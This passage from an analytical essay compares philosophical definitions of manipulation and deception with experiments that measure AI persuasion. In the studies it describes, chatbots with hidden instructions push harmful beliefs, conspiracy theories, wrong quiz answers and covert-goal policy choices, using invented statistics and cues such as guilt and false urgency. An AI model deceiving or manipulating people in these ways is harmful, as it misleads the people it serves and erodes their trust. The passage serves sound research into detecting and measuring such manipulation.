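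This suggests a broader definition, on which manipulation stops people's reasoning from serving their ends. Gorin offers two counterexamples. In the first, a doctor uses the same framing trick to help a severely depressed patient make the choice she would endorse when well, so the trick helps her reasoning serve her ends. In the second, Jacques believes that life would be meaningless without God and that he would then have no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who will inherit his money, finds the best arguments against God's existence and presents them to him. Jacques thinks them over carefully, accepts them and kills himself.

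James uses only arguments, and Jacques reasons well by his own standards. Gorin concludes that someone can manipulate another person using only good reasons or sound arguments. In later work, which the Encyclopedia quotes, he describes manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons", whether or not it damages the target's reasoning. This description fits James, who presumably chose his arguments because they would lead to Jacques's death and would have used bad ones if they had worked better. However, it again locates the fault in James's mind rather than in Jacques's.

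In *Manipulation and liability to defensive harm*, Renzo (2021) focuses more on the target. On his account, a manipulator interferes with the target's capacity to respond to reasons by using the target's own powers of deliberation. Hitting someone on the head would also interfere with that capacity, but it wouldn't be manipulation because it doesn't use her deliberation. The target of manipulation might fail to do what she has reason to do, or might do the right thing for the wrong reason, as when someone supports a policy against discrimination only because a colleague has persuaded him that it will impress the boss.

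Noggle's Mistake Account appears in a 2025 book and again in Noggle (2026), *The Mistake Account of Manipulation*. As the Encyclopedia describes it, manipulation is influence that works by inducing a mistake. A trick induces a false belief, an unsuitable emotion or some other faulty state of mind. Pressure induces *akrasia*, acting against one's own better judgement. If Tonya still thinks that Y is the better choice but does X because she can't stand another evening of Irving's nagging, her mistake is in her choice, not her beliefs. This definition covers both tricks and pressure, which few others do. Cohen doubts that manipulative pressure works through akrasia, and he has a point, because once Irving has made it clear that he will never stop, doing X to get some peace may be sensible.

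### Five test cases

The definitions differ on which of these five kinds of influence count as manipulation: a subliminal advertisement that works, nagging, a graphic picture of diseased lungs on a cigarette packet, an honest stranger's directions to the station, and Jones's use of Scripture. Philosophers have given some of the answers below, and the others seem the most natural way to apply the definitions.

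| Is it manipulation? | Subliminal advert | Nagging | Smoking picture | Directions | Jones's Scripture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Literal bypassing** | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| **Any non-rational influence** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Perhaps | No |
| **Hidden influence** | Yes | No | No | No | If hiding his doubts is enough |
| **Failure to track reasons** | Yes | Usually | No | No | Yes |
| **Interference with responding to reasons** | Doubtful | Probably | No | No | Yes |
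| **Induced mistake** | Probably | If she acts against her judgement | No | No | Yes |

The second row shows the result of stretching "bypassing" to cover every influence that isn't a rational argument. Smokers may learn nothing new from the picture of diseased lungs and still want to quit after seeing it, but few people would call the picture manipulative. Klenk points out that people often accept what others tell them without conscious deliberation, so testimony, such as directions, also bypasses reason in this sense. A definition that counts honest directions as manipulation is too broad to be useful.

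Renzo's account has the opposite difficulty with the subliminal advertisement. If the message never enters the viewer's deliberation, it doesn't use her deliberation against her. Mele's brainwashed academic raises the same problem, and Renzo thinks such cases may need a separate analysis.

The last three definitions clear the smoking picture of manipulation only if the fear it causes is roughly in proportion to the danger. This can be measured when the risk is known. If a smoker's risk of some disease is 15%, a picture that moves the average estimate from 5% to 14% has corrected a mistake, while one that moves it to 60% has caused one. Most choices, though, have no agreed figure for comparison. The Encyclopedia reports Sarah Skwire's complaint that two economists call sales practices manipulative because poorer customers make choices the economists wouldn't make. An experimenter who decides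 what counts as a mistake could easily judge by their own preferences in the same way.

Even an obvious mistake may not reveal a manipulator. The lying salesman and the sincere one, for example, gave the same false warning about arsenic. In Renzo's version, Al gives Bianca overwhelming but false evidence that Clint is about to set off a bomb. She reasons the same way whether Al is lying or sincere, so no experiment on Bianca could tell the two cases apart. An experiment on the hearer can, however, test whether a kind of message works by some process other than weighing reasons. Researchers have three main ways to do this, and each can go wrong.

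### Varying the quality of the arguments

If people are weighing reasons, good arguments should move them more than bad ones. The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo built their influential elaboration likelihood model around this idea, and set it out at length in 1986. In their model, people can be persuaded by a central route, where they think carefully about the arguments, or a peripheral route, where they rely on cues such as the speaker's expertise or attractiveness. They are more likely to take the central route if the subject matters to them and they have time to think.

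In a 1981 experiment, Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman had students listen to either strong or weak arguments for a compulsory final exam. The researchers also varied whether the source was an expert, and whether the exam would start soon enough to affect the students or only ten years later. The quality of the arguments made more difference to students who would have to take the exam, while the expertise of the source made more difference to those who wouldn't.

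The same design could test whether a guilt appeal weakens people's reasoning. We write a charity letter in four versions, with strong or weak arguments and with or without the guilt appeal, and assign them at random. Imagine that they raise support for the charity by these amounts on a 100-point scale:

| | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without guilt appeal** | +18 | +4 | 14 |
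| **With guilt appeal** | +19 | +16 | 3 |

Readers respond to the quality of the charity's case when its letter has no guilt appeal, but with the appeal they support the charity almost as much when the case is weak. We could then repeat the experiment with readers who have to decide tomorrow how to spend their own money. If the guilt appeal no longer increases support for the letter with the weak case, it had worked because readers weren't thinking much. If it still increases support, it works even on people who have a good reason to think.

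A more innocent explanation of these figures is that the strong letter may already have convinced nearly everyone who was open to persuasion, leaving the guilt appeal little to add. To rule this out, researchers would have to check that adding something else, such as another good argument, could still raise support above 19 points.

A deeper problem is that researchers in this tradition usually call an argument "strong" if it provokes mostly favourable thoughts when tested beforehand on a separate group. So an argument counts as strong because people find it convincing, not because it is good. An invented statistic could easily pass this test. The experiment would then show that people respond to what looks like evidence, as people who are being deceived also do.

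Arie Kruglanski and Erik Thompson argued in 1999 against two-route models of persuasion. They held that there is only one route, because an expert's endorsement and an argument are both evidence from which people draw conclusions. In the usual experiments, the arguments were long and complicated while the information about the speaker was short and simple, which could explain why only motivated people bothered with the arguments. When Kruglanski and Thompson made the information about the speaker longer and harder to process, motivated people relied on it too.

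If they are right, relying on a cue isn't a way of bypassing reason. A patient who takes a drug because a specialist recommends it may not care how well the specialist explains the chemistry. She would look insensitive to argument quality in the experiment, although it is reasonable to trust the specialist. Two-route theorists can agree that cues are often sensible guides, so this objection holds whichever side is right. A smaller difference between the effects of strong and weak arguments shows that people relied less on the arguments, but not that they relied on something bad.

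The design also fails to identify James as a manipulator. His arguments against God's existence were strong, Jacques was highly motivated, and weak arguments would presumably not have persuaded him.

### Disclosing the influence

The philosopher Alan Strudler says that changing a person's behaviour is manipulation if it is done through a chain of events that works "only because the person is unaware of that chain". We could test for this by telling half the participants in an experiment how they are being influenced and seeing whether the influence still works. In *Manipulation in politics and public policy*, Dowding and Oprea (2024) propose a related thought experiment, a "hypothetical disclosure test", to measure *how* manipulative an influence is.

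*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* carried out a real version with 488 people. Participants asked a chatbot for advice on one of eight topics, and the chatbot had secret instructions to push them towards a harmful belief. For example, it might favour high-risk decisions when someone asked about managing money. After the chatbot's third reply, 238 randomly chosen participants saw a notice warning that it could be manipulative. From then on, the interface showed them the chatbot's tactics and hidden incentives. The other 250 talked to the same chatbot without the warning or the added information.

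On a 100-point scale, belief in the harmful claim rose by 15.3 points without the warning notices and by 3.3 points with them, a reduction of 78%. After adjusting for topic, the difference was about 12 points, with a margin of error of roughly 4. Some of the 3.3-point rise may have occurred during the first three replies, before anyone had seen a warning.

This is good evidence that the notices protected people from this chatbot, but weaker evidence that the chatbot had been bypassing their reason, because the notices not only named the tactics and explained how these might work, but also revealed the chatbot's goal and in effect warned people not to trust it. Average agreement that the chatbot had good intentions fell from 5.0 to 3.5 on a seven-point scale, and people rated it as less reliable, less sincere and even less capable. The study didn't test the parts of the interface separately.

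Distrust alone could fully explain why a speaker loses influence once you learn his motive. If a friend tells you that the man recommending a restaurant owns it, you will probably discount his praise. It doesn't follow that his praise had bypassed your reason before. You had been weighing it sensibly, as the word of someone with nothing to gain. Your friend exposed the man's influence but also gave you new evidence about how far to trust him.

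We can get a hint of how participants resisted from their messages to the chatbot. Of the 1,927 messages from people who saw the notices, 28% disputed the content of the chatbot's advice and fewer than 5% challenged its motives, so many people were arguing with the chatbot rather than simply dismissing it. People who more often disputed the content moved slightly less towards the harmful belief, but they may have been harder to persuade in the first place. The researchers analysed only the conversations with notices, so we don't know whether people argued any less without them.

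A better experiment would add an honest chatbot and show half of its users a similar warning. If they rejected its advice too, the warning would just be making people more suspicious in general, as critics say of games like *Bad News*. The researchers could also tell one group only the names of the tactics and another only the chatbot's aim. If naming the tactics alone made little difference, that would suggest the hidden aim had mattered more than the wording.

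Studies of disclosed nudges have come closer to separating these. A nudge steers people's choices without forbidding anything, for instance by making one option the default. In a 2015 study by George Loewenstein and colleagues, people filled in a hypothetical advance directive, a document recording which treatments they would want if they became too ill to decide. One option was already selected as the default. The researchers told some people about the default before they chose, and told others afterwards and let them change their answers. The default still influenced their choices. In a 2018 laboratory experiment, Hendrik Bruns and colleagues used a default to raise contributions to climate protection. They told some participants that the default might influence them, some what it was for, and some both. None of these messages noticeably weakened the default's effect.

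Defaults therefore don't seem to depend on secrecy, at least in these experiments, while the DISARM chatbot's influence largely disappeared when people learned about it. The two cases aren't quite comparable, however, because people who learn that a default is meant to protect the climate have little reason to resent it. A disclosed default that benefited the experimenter financially might have been less effective.

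The fact that defaults still work when disclosed also doesn't show that they respect people's reason. Two lines in an optical illusion still look unequal after you have measured them and found them equal. Similarly, a default might work because people are lazy, and telling them so may not change that. Nagging and the roach motel also still work when disclosed, because everyone already knows about them. Klenk observes that a disclaimer may help against hidden influence but do nothing against other kinds of manipulation.

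Disclosure can even strengthen an influence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* cites earlier research in which people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted, perhaps because refusing would have looked like an accusation. So an influence that depends on secrecy can survive disclosure for social reasons, and one that doesn't depend on it can fail because people stop trusting the speaker. The design best suits the hidden-influence definition, and even for that definition it needs the honest chatbot for comparison.

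### Arguing for true and for false claims

The third design tests whether a method of persuasion works better for true claims than for false ones. True claims usually have better evidence, so people who weigh the evidence well should be easier to persuade of them. If the method works equally well for both, its success doesn't seem to depend on the evidence. To test this, researchers can have the same speaker use the method to argue for true claims with some people and for false claims with others.

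Take two imaginary chatbots. Each talks to people who start out 50% confident in a claim, and we measure how far they move in the direction it argues for:

| | Arguing for a truth | Arguing for a falsehood | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chatbot A** | 12 points | 11 points | 1 point |
| **Chatbot B** | 12 points | 2 points | 10 points |

It is tempting to say that chatbot B persuades people by reason and chatbot A by something else. But A's figures are just what we would expect from excellent reasoners who couldn't check what it told them. Imagine that A supports every claim with a convincing statistic, real for the true claims and invented for the false ones. A careful listener knows that chatbots sometimes make things up, so she treats the statistic as modest evidence. Say she thinks it 1.63 times as likely that she would hear such a statistic if the claim were true than if it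 were false. By the rules of probability,

odds after = odds before × 1.63 = 1 × 1.63,

which is a confidence of 1.63 / 2.63, or 62%. She has moved 12 points. If she can't distinguish the invented statistic from the real one, she should move just as far towards the falsehood. The difference between 12 and 11 points could easily be chance.

Like Bianca with Al's evidence about the bomb, she reasoned properly from bad information. On Noggle's account, the chatbot still manipulated her if it works by giving her false beliefs, and on Renzo's it did if someone intended this. On the literal definition it didn't, because the statistic influenced her only through her reasoning. A small truth advantage is therefore evidence that people were misled or misjudged what they heard, but not that anything bypassed their reason.

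Chatbot B's figures are ambiguous too. Its listeners may have seen through the false claims, or it may have argued for them badly.

A large set of experiments came close to this design. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each then talked to a chatbot that argued either for the theory or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and only 2% true, so arguing against them nearly always meant arguing for the truth. The first three experiments used versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was no longer a leading model by then:

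| Version of GPT-4o | Shift when arguing for the theory | Shift when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safeguards removed** | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| **Standard** | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| **Told to use only accurate claims** | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

The first two rows look like chatbot A. The difference between the two shifts is not statistically significant in either row. Costello and colleagues conclude that the chatbots persuaded people with what looked like facts, and that people "cannot audit veracity mid-conversation". This seems right. In a fourth experiment, which used newer models, 89% of the checked claims that Google's Gemini 3 Pro made in favour of the conspiracy theories were false, yet it still moved people 16 points towards the theories. People also rated the arguments for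 conspiracy theories as somewhat stronger than the arguments against them.

However, the standard chatbot made false claims about five times as often when it argued for a conspiracy theory as when it argued against one. These claims may have made up for a shortage of real evidence, in which case the truth would have had an advantage if both sides had been honest. People had also chosen theories that they found partly believable, so the chatbot that told them the truth usually contradicted them, and they found it less collaborative. An experiment that included some real conspiracies, such as Watergate, could separate the effect of truth from the effect of disagreement.

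The averages also don't show that the truth was more likely to produce a big change of mind, while the falsehoods more often produced small ones. With the safeguards removed, 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it.

The third row looks more like chatbot B because the researchers changed the chatbot's instructions, not because the participants had become better at reasoning. When told to use only accurate claims, the chatbot failed to argue for the conspiracy theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, often because it argued against the theory instead. Belief fell by 14 points in those conversations, which pulled down the average. Even when it did argue for the theory, it was only 64% as persuasive as the standard version. So the truth advantage came from what the chatbot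 would and could say. This is even clearer with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which mostly refused to promote the theories. Although it was instructed to convince people, their belief in the theories fell by 14 points after they talked to it.

If people believed the falsehoods because they couldn't check them, they should change their minds when someone does the checking. People who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory from the version of the chatbot without safeguards later learned that it had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. Their belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. This fits the idea that they were reasoning properly. But learning that they had been deceived could also have lowered their belief by making them distrustful, as the notices in DISARM may have done. The correction also came from another persuasive chatbot, whose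 claims they could check no better than those of the first.

People were more discriminating about what they would say in public than about what they believed. In the fourth experiment, they wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. Arguments against the theories reduced the share of people willing to publish a post in favour by 24 percentage points. With the three models that usually followed their instructions, arguments for the theories increased it by 4 to 9 points, none of them statistically significant. The same models had changed private belief about equally in both directions. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful when they might spread something false. If so, a truth-swap experiment with the same chatbot and the same people can find almost no truth advantage when it measures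 belief and a large one when it measures willingness to post.

Giving half the people a search engine and ten minutes to use it would test more directly whether they had been unable to check. If chatbot A's 12 and 11 points became 12 and 2, its listeners had only lacked the means to find out. If the figures stayed the same, the chatbot might have discouraged them from looking, or they might not have bothered. Their search records would help distinguish between these two explanations.

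Looking up claims would be less useful against a chatbot that misleads people with true statements. Costello and colleagues examined the quarter of conversations with the most accurate chatbot claims in each of the first three experiments. When the chatbot in these conversations argued for the conspiracy theory, belief still rose by 10.7 points with the safeguards removed, 11.5 with the standard version and 5.1 with the version told to be accurate. Someone who looked up each claim in these conversations would have found that most were true.

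## Definitions that turn on what the person would otherwise have believed

Counterfactual accounts compare what a hearer believes after a message with what she would otherwise have believed, leaving out the speaker's aims and the hearer's train of thought. Their results therefore depend heavily on what "otherwise" means.

### Only one of the two beliefs is ever observed

Suppose Nadia is wondering whether a heat pump would lower her heating bills. On a scale from 0 (certainly not) to 100 (certainly), she starts at 40. She reads an installer's brochure and moves to 55. If she had read a neutral leaflet instead, she would have moved to 52. Compared with the leaflet, the effect of the brochure on Nadia is

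effect = belief with the message − belief under the baseline = 55 − 52 = 3.

Her belief shifted by 15 points, but the leaflet would have produced 12 of them.

Statisticians call the 55 and the 52 *potential outcomes*. The textbook page *Problem of causal inference* gives a medical example. A patient called Joyce would live for four more years with the standard treatment but only one with a new operation. If she has the standard treatment, her doctors see her live for four years but never learn how long she would have lived after the operation. In *Statistics and Causal Inference*, Holland (1986) called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Giving Nadia both texts wouldn't solve it, because she can't forget the brochure before she reads the leaflet.

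An audience experiment can estimate a brochure's average effect on its readers, but not what any one reader would otherwise have believed. If the average effect is a 3-point rise in confidence, the brochure may have added 3 points for everyone, or 30 points for one reader in ten and nothing for the rest, or it may have raised half the readers by 23 points and lowered the other half by 17.

The average effect can be zero even when a campaign changes many people's minds. *Memory Manipulation* (2026) shows this with a mathematical model in which manipulation makes people more likely to recall evidence for one side. In a simple version with invented numbers, a thousand customers each wonder whether their own garage is honest, and half the garages are. Every customer once saw something that settles the question, but only 70% remember it. An advertising campaign raises the share who remember to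 90% among customers of honest garages and lowers it to 50% among customers of dishonest ones.

| | Sure the garage is honest | Sure it is dishonest | Remember nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No campaign** | 350 | 350 | 300, who are 50% confident it is honest |
| **Campaign** | 450 | 250 | 300, who are 17% confident it is honest |

Customers who know about the campaign and still remember nothing good become suspicious. Of the 300 who remember nothing, only 50 have honest garages, so their confidence should fall to 50/300, or 17%. Average confidence is 50% in both rows, although the campaign has made another 100 people certain that their garage is honest. This depends on the customers knowing how the campaign affects their memory. If they didn't know, those who remember nothing would stay at 50% and the average would rise to 60%.

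### Teaching, failure and standing still

A change of belief isn't sufficient for manipulation, because good teaching also changes beliefs. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, people used a slider to rate statements such as "Companies generally act in users' best interests" before and after talking to a chatbot. Some of the chatbots had a harmful hidden incentive and others a prosocial one, but a move from 40 to 55 looks the same on the slider in either case. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind paper, calls its measure of changed beliefs and behaviour "persuasive efficacy" because honest persuasion may have caused some of the change.

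Manipulation also doesn't require a change in what the person believes, if failed attempts count. Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, covers only *attempts* to manipulate.

Manipulation can succeed without changing a belief. Suppose a neighbour shows Nadia his enormous electricity bill, which would have lowered her confidence from 40 to 20, but the installer persuades her that the neighbour is a crank. She stays at 40, which is 20 points higher than she would have been without the installer. A counterfactual definition correctly counts those 20 points as the installer's effect, but measuring her confidence before and after the conversation would show no effect.

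Defenders of a counterfactual account can reply that they are defining *successful* manipulation, and that an effect on belief is only one part of the definition. Another part has to separate manipulation from teaching. Robert Goodin's 1980 test, also in the Encyclopedia, asks whether the influence is deceptive and whether it goes against what its targets presumably want. Anne Barnhill requires that the target fall short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion, typically in a way that isn't in the target's interest. In *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, Dung (2025) requires that a deceptive AI system be able to produce false beliefs in others to achieve its own goals.

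These additions separate the installer from a good teacher, but they bring back the difficulties of the other accounts. Dung's condition requires knowing the system's goals, though he attributes goals to it only as a useful way to explain and predict its behaviour. Barnhill's condition requires standards for beliefs and emotions. The alternative is to choose a baseline that separates the two cases without an added condition.

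### Five baselines for one brochure

The most obvious baseline is silence from the installer. If Nadia would have stayed at 40 without the brochure, its effect is 15 points. But without it she might have searched online or rung a rival firm, so even this baseline involves a guess about what she would have done.

With neutral information as the baseline, the effect is 3 points. This better measures what the installer's way of presenting the subject added, provided the leaflet is neutral. In the DeepMind study, people in the comparison group read information cards instead of talking to a chatbot, but the researchers had chosen cards that favoured one option. The results therefore measure the chatbot's effect relative to one-sided reading. If the cards and the chatbot had misled people equally, the estimated effect would have been zero.

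We can't use either of these baselines to judge whether the brochure did Nadia any good. The natural standard for that seems to be whether it brought her belief about the heat pump closer to the truth or moved it further away, which depends on whether the pump would lower her bills. But by that standard alone, an installer who makes up all his figures helps Nadia if he happens to be right about her house.

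One could also ask Nadia a year later whether she is glad the brochure influenced her. This respects her own judgement, but people sometimes come to approve of what a manipulator has done to them. A man who joins a sect may be sincerely grateful to the recruiter who lied to him. People may also resent honest advice that turned out badly by chance.

Careful deliberation is a more demanding baseline. Suppose Nadia had studied the evidence on both sides and taken as long as she needed. Call the belief she would have reached *d*. We can then measure how far the brochure led her astray:

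distance after the message − distance under the baseline = |55 − d| − |baseline belief − d|.

A negative result means that the brochure brought her closer to her considered view. The table gives the distances for three values of *d*.

| Deliberation would lead to | Silence (40) | Neutral leaflet (52) | Brochure (55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **60** | 20 | 8 | 5 |
| **50** | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| **35** | 5 | 17 | 20 |

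If deliberation would lead her to 60, the brochure helped her, slightly more than the leaflet would have. If deliberation would lead her to 35, the brochure misled her, but the leaflet would have caused most of the same error. That is perhaps because a short text can be neutral in tone and still omit the fact that matters most to a particular reader, in her case how badly heat pumps can perform in a draughty house.

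In the middle row, where Nadia's considered view is 50, the brochure leaves her better off than silence would but worse off than the leaflet would. So we can't say whether the brochure misled her until we specify which of the two would have replaced it.

### Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, turns careful deliberation into a definition. Someone is in *semi-ideal conditions* for a question or a choice if she

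1. has in front of her all the available information that is relevant to it, and
2. has had enough time to deliberate, given how difficult it is.

Tarsney calls a statement *deceptive* about a question if it tends to move a person's beliefs further from those she would endorse in semi-ideal conditions. A statement is *manipulative* about a choice if it tends to move her behaviour further from what she would endorse in those conditions. In the simplest case, it makes her choose an option that she would, in those conditions, consider worse than the one she would have chosen without it. Misleading Nadia about her heating bills is therefore deception, while getting her to buy the wrong heating system is manipulation.

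The conditions are *semi*-ideal because she sees only what is publicly available and may misread it or reason badly. Tarsney wants conditions that researchers could roughly create, so that they can ask people what they think instead of deciding what it would be rational for them to think.

The word "endorse" also matters. A perfectly informed Nadia wouldn't pay for a survey of her house, since she would already know the results, but she would endorse the real Nadia's decision to get one. So a salesman who talks the real Nadia out of the survey may be manipulating her, even though her informed self wouldn't have bought one either.

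Tarsney proposes the definition for rules about AI systems, which he thinks should meet stricter standards than people do. It covers true statements that mislead, such as endless accurate reports of crimes by members of one group, and applying it doesn't require knowing what a language model believes or intends. Tarsney prefers it to a definition based on the truth because a truth-based definition might allow, or even require, an AI system to hide evidence about a vaccine's side effects so that people reach the justified belief that vaccines are safe.

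"Further from" needs a measure of distance. The table above used points on the scale, but Tarsney also suggests measures such as Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare probabilities. If *q* is the probability Nadia would endorse on reflection and *p* is the one she has now, the divergence is

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Suppose someone would, on reflection, put the chance of her cellar flooding at 5%. She starts out believing it is 10%, and an estate agent talks her down to 0.1%. Measured in percentage points, her error shrinks from 5 to 4.9. But the divergence rises from about 0.02 to 0.15, because it is large when someone is almost certain that something won't happen when it might. Whether the agent counts as having deceived her therefore depends on which measure the definition uses.

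### Objections to Tarsney's definition

By design, the definition applies equally to a liar and to someone who makes an honest mistake. Under it, a chatbot that repeats a misprint in a railway timetable deceives passengers about when their train leaves. Berger (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, objects that definitions of this kind don't match what people mean by strategic deception, and that they cover fairly simple kinds of deception that pose less danger. They also give researchers little guidance on what to look for inside a model. On Berger's own definition, a system strategically deceives someone only if it represents a claim as false, wants the person to believe it, and acts as it does because it expects that to produce the belief. He uses "believes" and "wants" so broadly that even a thermostat has simple beliefs and desires.

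Tarsney has a reasonable answer to part of this. A passenger who misses the train has the same complaint whatever went on inside the chatbot, and a rule can protect passengers without referring to the chatbot's aims. This is a reason to regulate misleading statements, but it doesn't show that all of them are deceptive in the ordinary sense.

The definition can also exclude people who seem to be manipulators. In Gorin's example, James presents the best arguments against God's existence so that his cousin Jacques will kill himself. James may only be leading Jacques to conclusions that Jacques would endorse in semi-ideal conditions. In Breakey's example, Anna hides facts about fetal development from Bob. Under the definition, she doesn't mislead him if he would have agreed with her after seeing all the facts.

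The test can also count true statements as deceptive. A man might reason so badly that he would still believe the earth is flat after reading everything about it. If a geography teacher convinces him that it is round, the test counts this as deception, because the teacher has moved him away from the belief he would endorse. Tarsney accepts that people in semi-ideal conditions may reason badly, since he doesn't want developers or regulators to decide who reasons well. The result is still hard to accept when the question has such a clear answer.

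Whistleblowing raises a similar problem. Suppose an engineer truthfully tells a neighbour in private that the local factory is poisoning the river, though every public record indicates otherwise. From the public records alone, the neighbour would conclude that the river is safe. The engineer's warning moves him away from that conclusion, so it counts as deceptive unless "available information" includes what she has just told him. If it does, a defender of the definition has to explain why available information doesn't also include a liar's false testimony.

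The standard depends on what a particular hearer would endorse, so the same statement can deceive one person and help another. The brochure misleads Nadia if her considered view would be 35 and helps her if it would be 60. Nobody could tell which is the case from the brochure alone.

To apply the definition directly, researchers would measure what people believe before and after reading an AI system's output, and what they endorse under conditions as close to semi-ideal as the researchers can create. Tarsney says that testing even one model this way would take thousands of hours of people's time, and that testing every modified version of a model is completely infeasible.

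### Borrowing the results of deliberative polls

Researchers can save effort by using deliberation that has already taken place. In a deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford in the 1980s, organisers ask a random sample of citizens for their views on some policies. The citizens then receive balanced briefing material, discuss the policies in small groups and question competing experts, after which the organisers ask for their views again.

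Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, compared the results of four such polls in the United States with the influence of chatbots. They used 65 proposals from the polls, which ran between 2019 and 2023, such as having the government give every adult $1,000 a month. About 4,100 Americans rated proposals on one of 12 topics, talked to one of six language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and then rated the proposals again. Three quarters discussed their topic with the model. The rest talked to it about travel, to control for the effects of chatting with a model and answering the same questions twice.

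The conversations about policy lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of the people who had them said their views had changed. Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after these conversations. The association was statistically significant for the questions about American politics and for those about chatbots. There was no such pattern after conversations about travel, so it seems to have come from discussing the topic.

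Hewitt and colleagues conclude that the models' influence was broadly desirable. The result is encouraging, but a positive correlation is easy to achieve. Suppose a deliberative poll changes average support for three proposals by +1, 0 and −1 points, and a chatbot changes it by +3, +2 and +1. The correlation is perfect, even though the chatbot raises support for every proposal by 2 points more than the poll did and moves people in the opposite direction on the last one. If a model pushed its maker's interests on one proposal out of 65, the correlation would hardly change. Hewitt and colleagues recommend examining each large difference from the polls, especially where it would benefit the company that made the model.

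Talking to a chatbot and deliberating with other people also affected the spread of opinions differently, which the averages don't show. In the deliberative polls, opinions moved closer together, and the gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by about 0.3 points on the 0 to 10 scale. After the chatbot conversations, opinions were slightly more spread out than before, though not significantly more than in the travel group, and the gap between the parties hadn't noticeably changed. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that the chatbots may have told people what they wanted to hear, which a political opponent in a discussion group is less likely to do.

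A deliberative poll is an imperfect stand-in for semi-ideal conditions. Experts choose the briefing material, and participants see much less than is publicly available. The results also go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed so much since the last poll. A chatbot might also give people important information that the briefing material left out. If this moved them away from the poll's result and towards what they would endorse with more information, the benchmark would count it against the chatbot.

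The people who deliberated weren't the people who talked to the chatbots, and the polls give only a group average, so they can't show whether deliberation would have moved a particular participant to 60 or to 35. Hewitt and colleagues point out that chatbots and discussion groups can produce similar opinion changes in quite different ways.

### Quizzes with known answers

For some questions, researchers can use the correct answer as the baseline. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues gave 888 people a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers. The questions covered general knowledge, illusions and forecasts, and people earned money for correct answers. Some took the quiz alone, while the others chatted with a persuader, either another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. For each question,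 the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer, and they paid human persuaders for succeeding.

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the answers right. The others scored as follows:

| Persuader | Arguing for the right answer | Arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude** | 82.4% correct | 55.1% correct |
| **Human** | 78.0% correct | 62.4% correct |

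To measure the effect of persuasion in this table, we have to compare each result with the group that took the quiz alone. When Claude argued for the wrong answer, people gave that answer about 45% of the time. People who worked alone got about 30% wrong, so Claude's deception accounts for roughly 15 percentage points. In a follow-up with DeepSeek V3, people scored 75.3% working alone, 83.6% with truthful persuasion and 57.8% with deceptive persuasion.

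Measured against the answers it could have changed, Claude was better at helping people than at misleading them. Its truthful arguments removed about 41% of the errors that people would otherwise have made (12.2 points out of 29.8), while its deceptive ones removed about 22% of their correct answers (15.1 out of 70.2). The deceptive arguments had a slightly larger effect in raw points, but Liu and colleagues note that a score of 70% leaves more room to fall than to rise.

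The size of the effect also depended on how long people had been using Claude. With each question, they became about 1.6 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong answer from it, but their acceptance of right answers did not clearly decline. People who had confidently rejected one of its wrong answers were also less likely to follow it afterwards, even though it was often right. So a shorter quiz would probably have made Claude look more harmful, and a longer one less so.

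Using the correct answer as the baseline avoids asking what anyone would conclude on reflection, but it works only for questions with a known answer. It also ignores the persuader's methods. If Claude had invented an expert to support a right answer, the quiz taker's score would have gone up and the invention would have counted as help.

The conditions set for the group that took the quiz alone were also a choice of baseline. Liu and colleagues banned participants from searching the web, so that group's 70.2% shows how people do from memory and guesswork. If searching had been allowed, people working alone would probably have scored higher, and Claude's honest help would have looked less valuable. Its deception might have looked more harmful, because people would have got more answers right without it, or less harmful, because they could have checked its claims.

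## Whether manipulative wording predicts how far people are moved

Counting manipulative cues in a chatbot's replies, such as appeals to guilt, is much cheaper than running an experiment on thousands of people. If chatbots that used more of these cues also changed more minds, a company could count them before releasing a chatbot and roughly predict its effect. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* tested this by measuring both how often the cues appeared and how far people were moved.

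### More cues, similar effects

The 10,101 participants lived in the UK, the US and India. Each considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two health supplements. About two thirds of them discussed it with Google's Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges, and the rest read information cards. The chatbot always had a covert goal of moving people towards one option. One version was also instructed to use manipulative cues, while the other was instructed not to deceive people or invent misinformation.

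The researchers looked for eight cues from El-Sayed and colleagues' catalogue: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other groups, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, making people doubt their own perception, and making them doubt the people and institutions around them. A language model checked every reply in the policy conversations. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies from the chatbot told to use them, and in 8.8% of those from the chatbot given only a covert goal.

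The effects on people differed much less:

| Outcome | Cards | Covert goal only | Covert goal and cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy: changed sides** | 31% | 46% | 49% |
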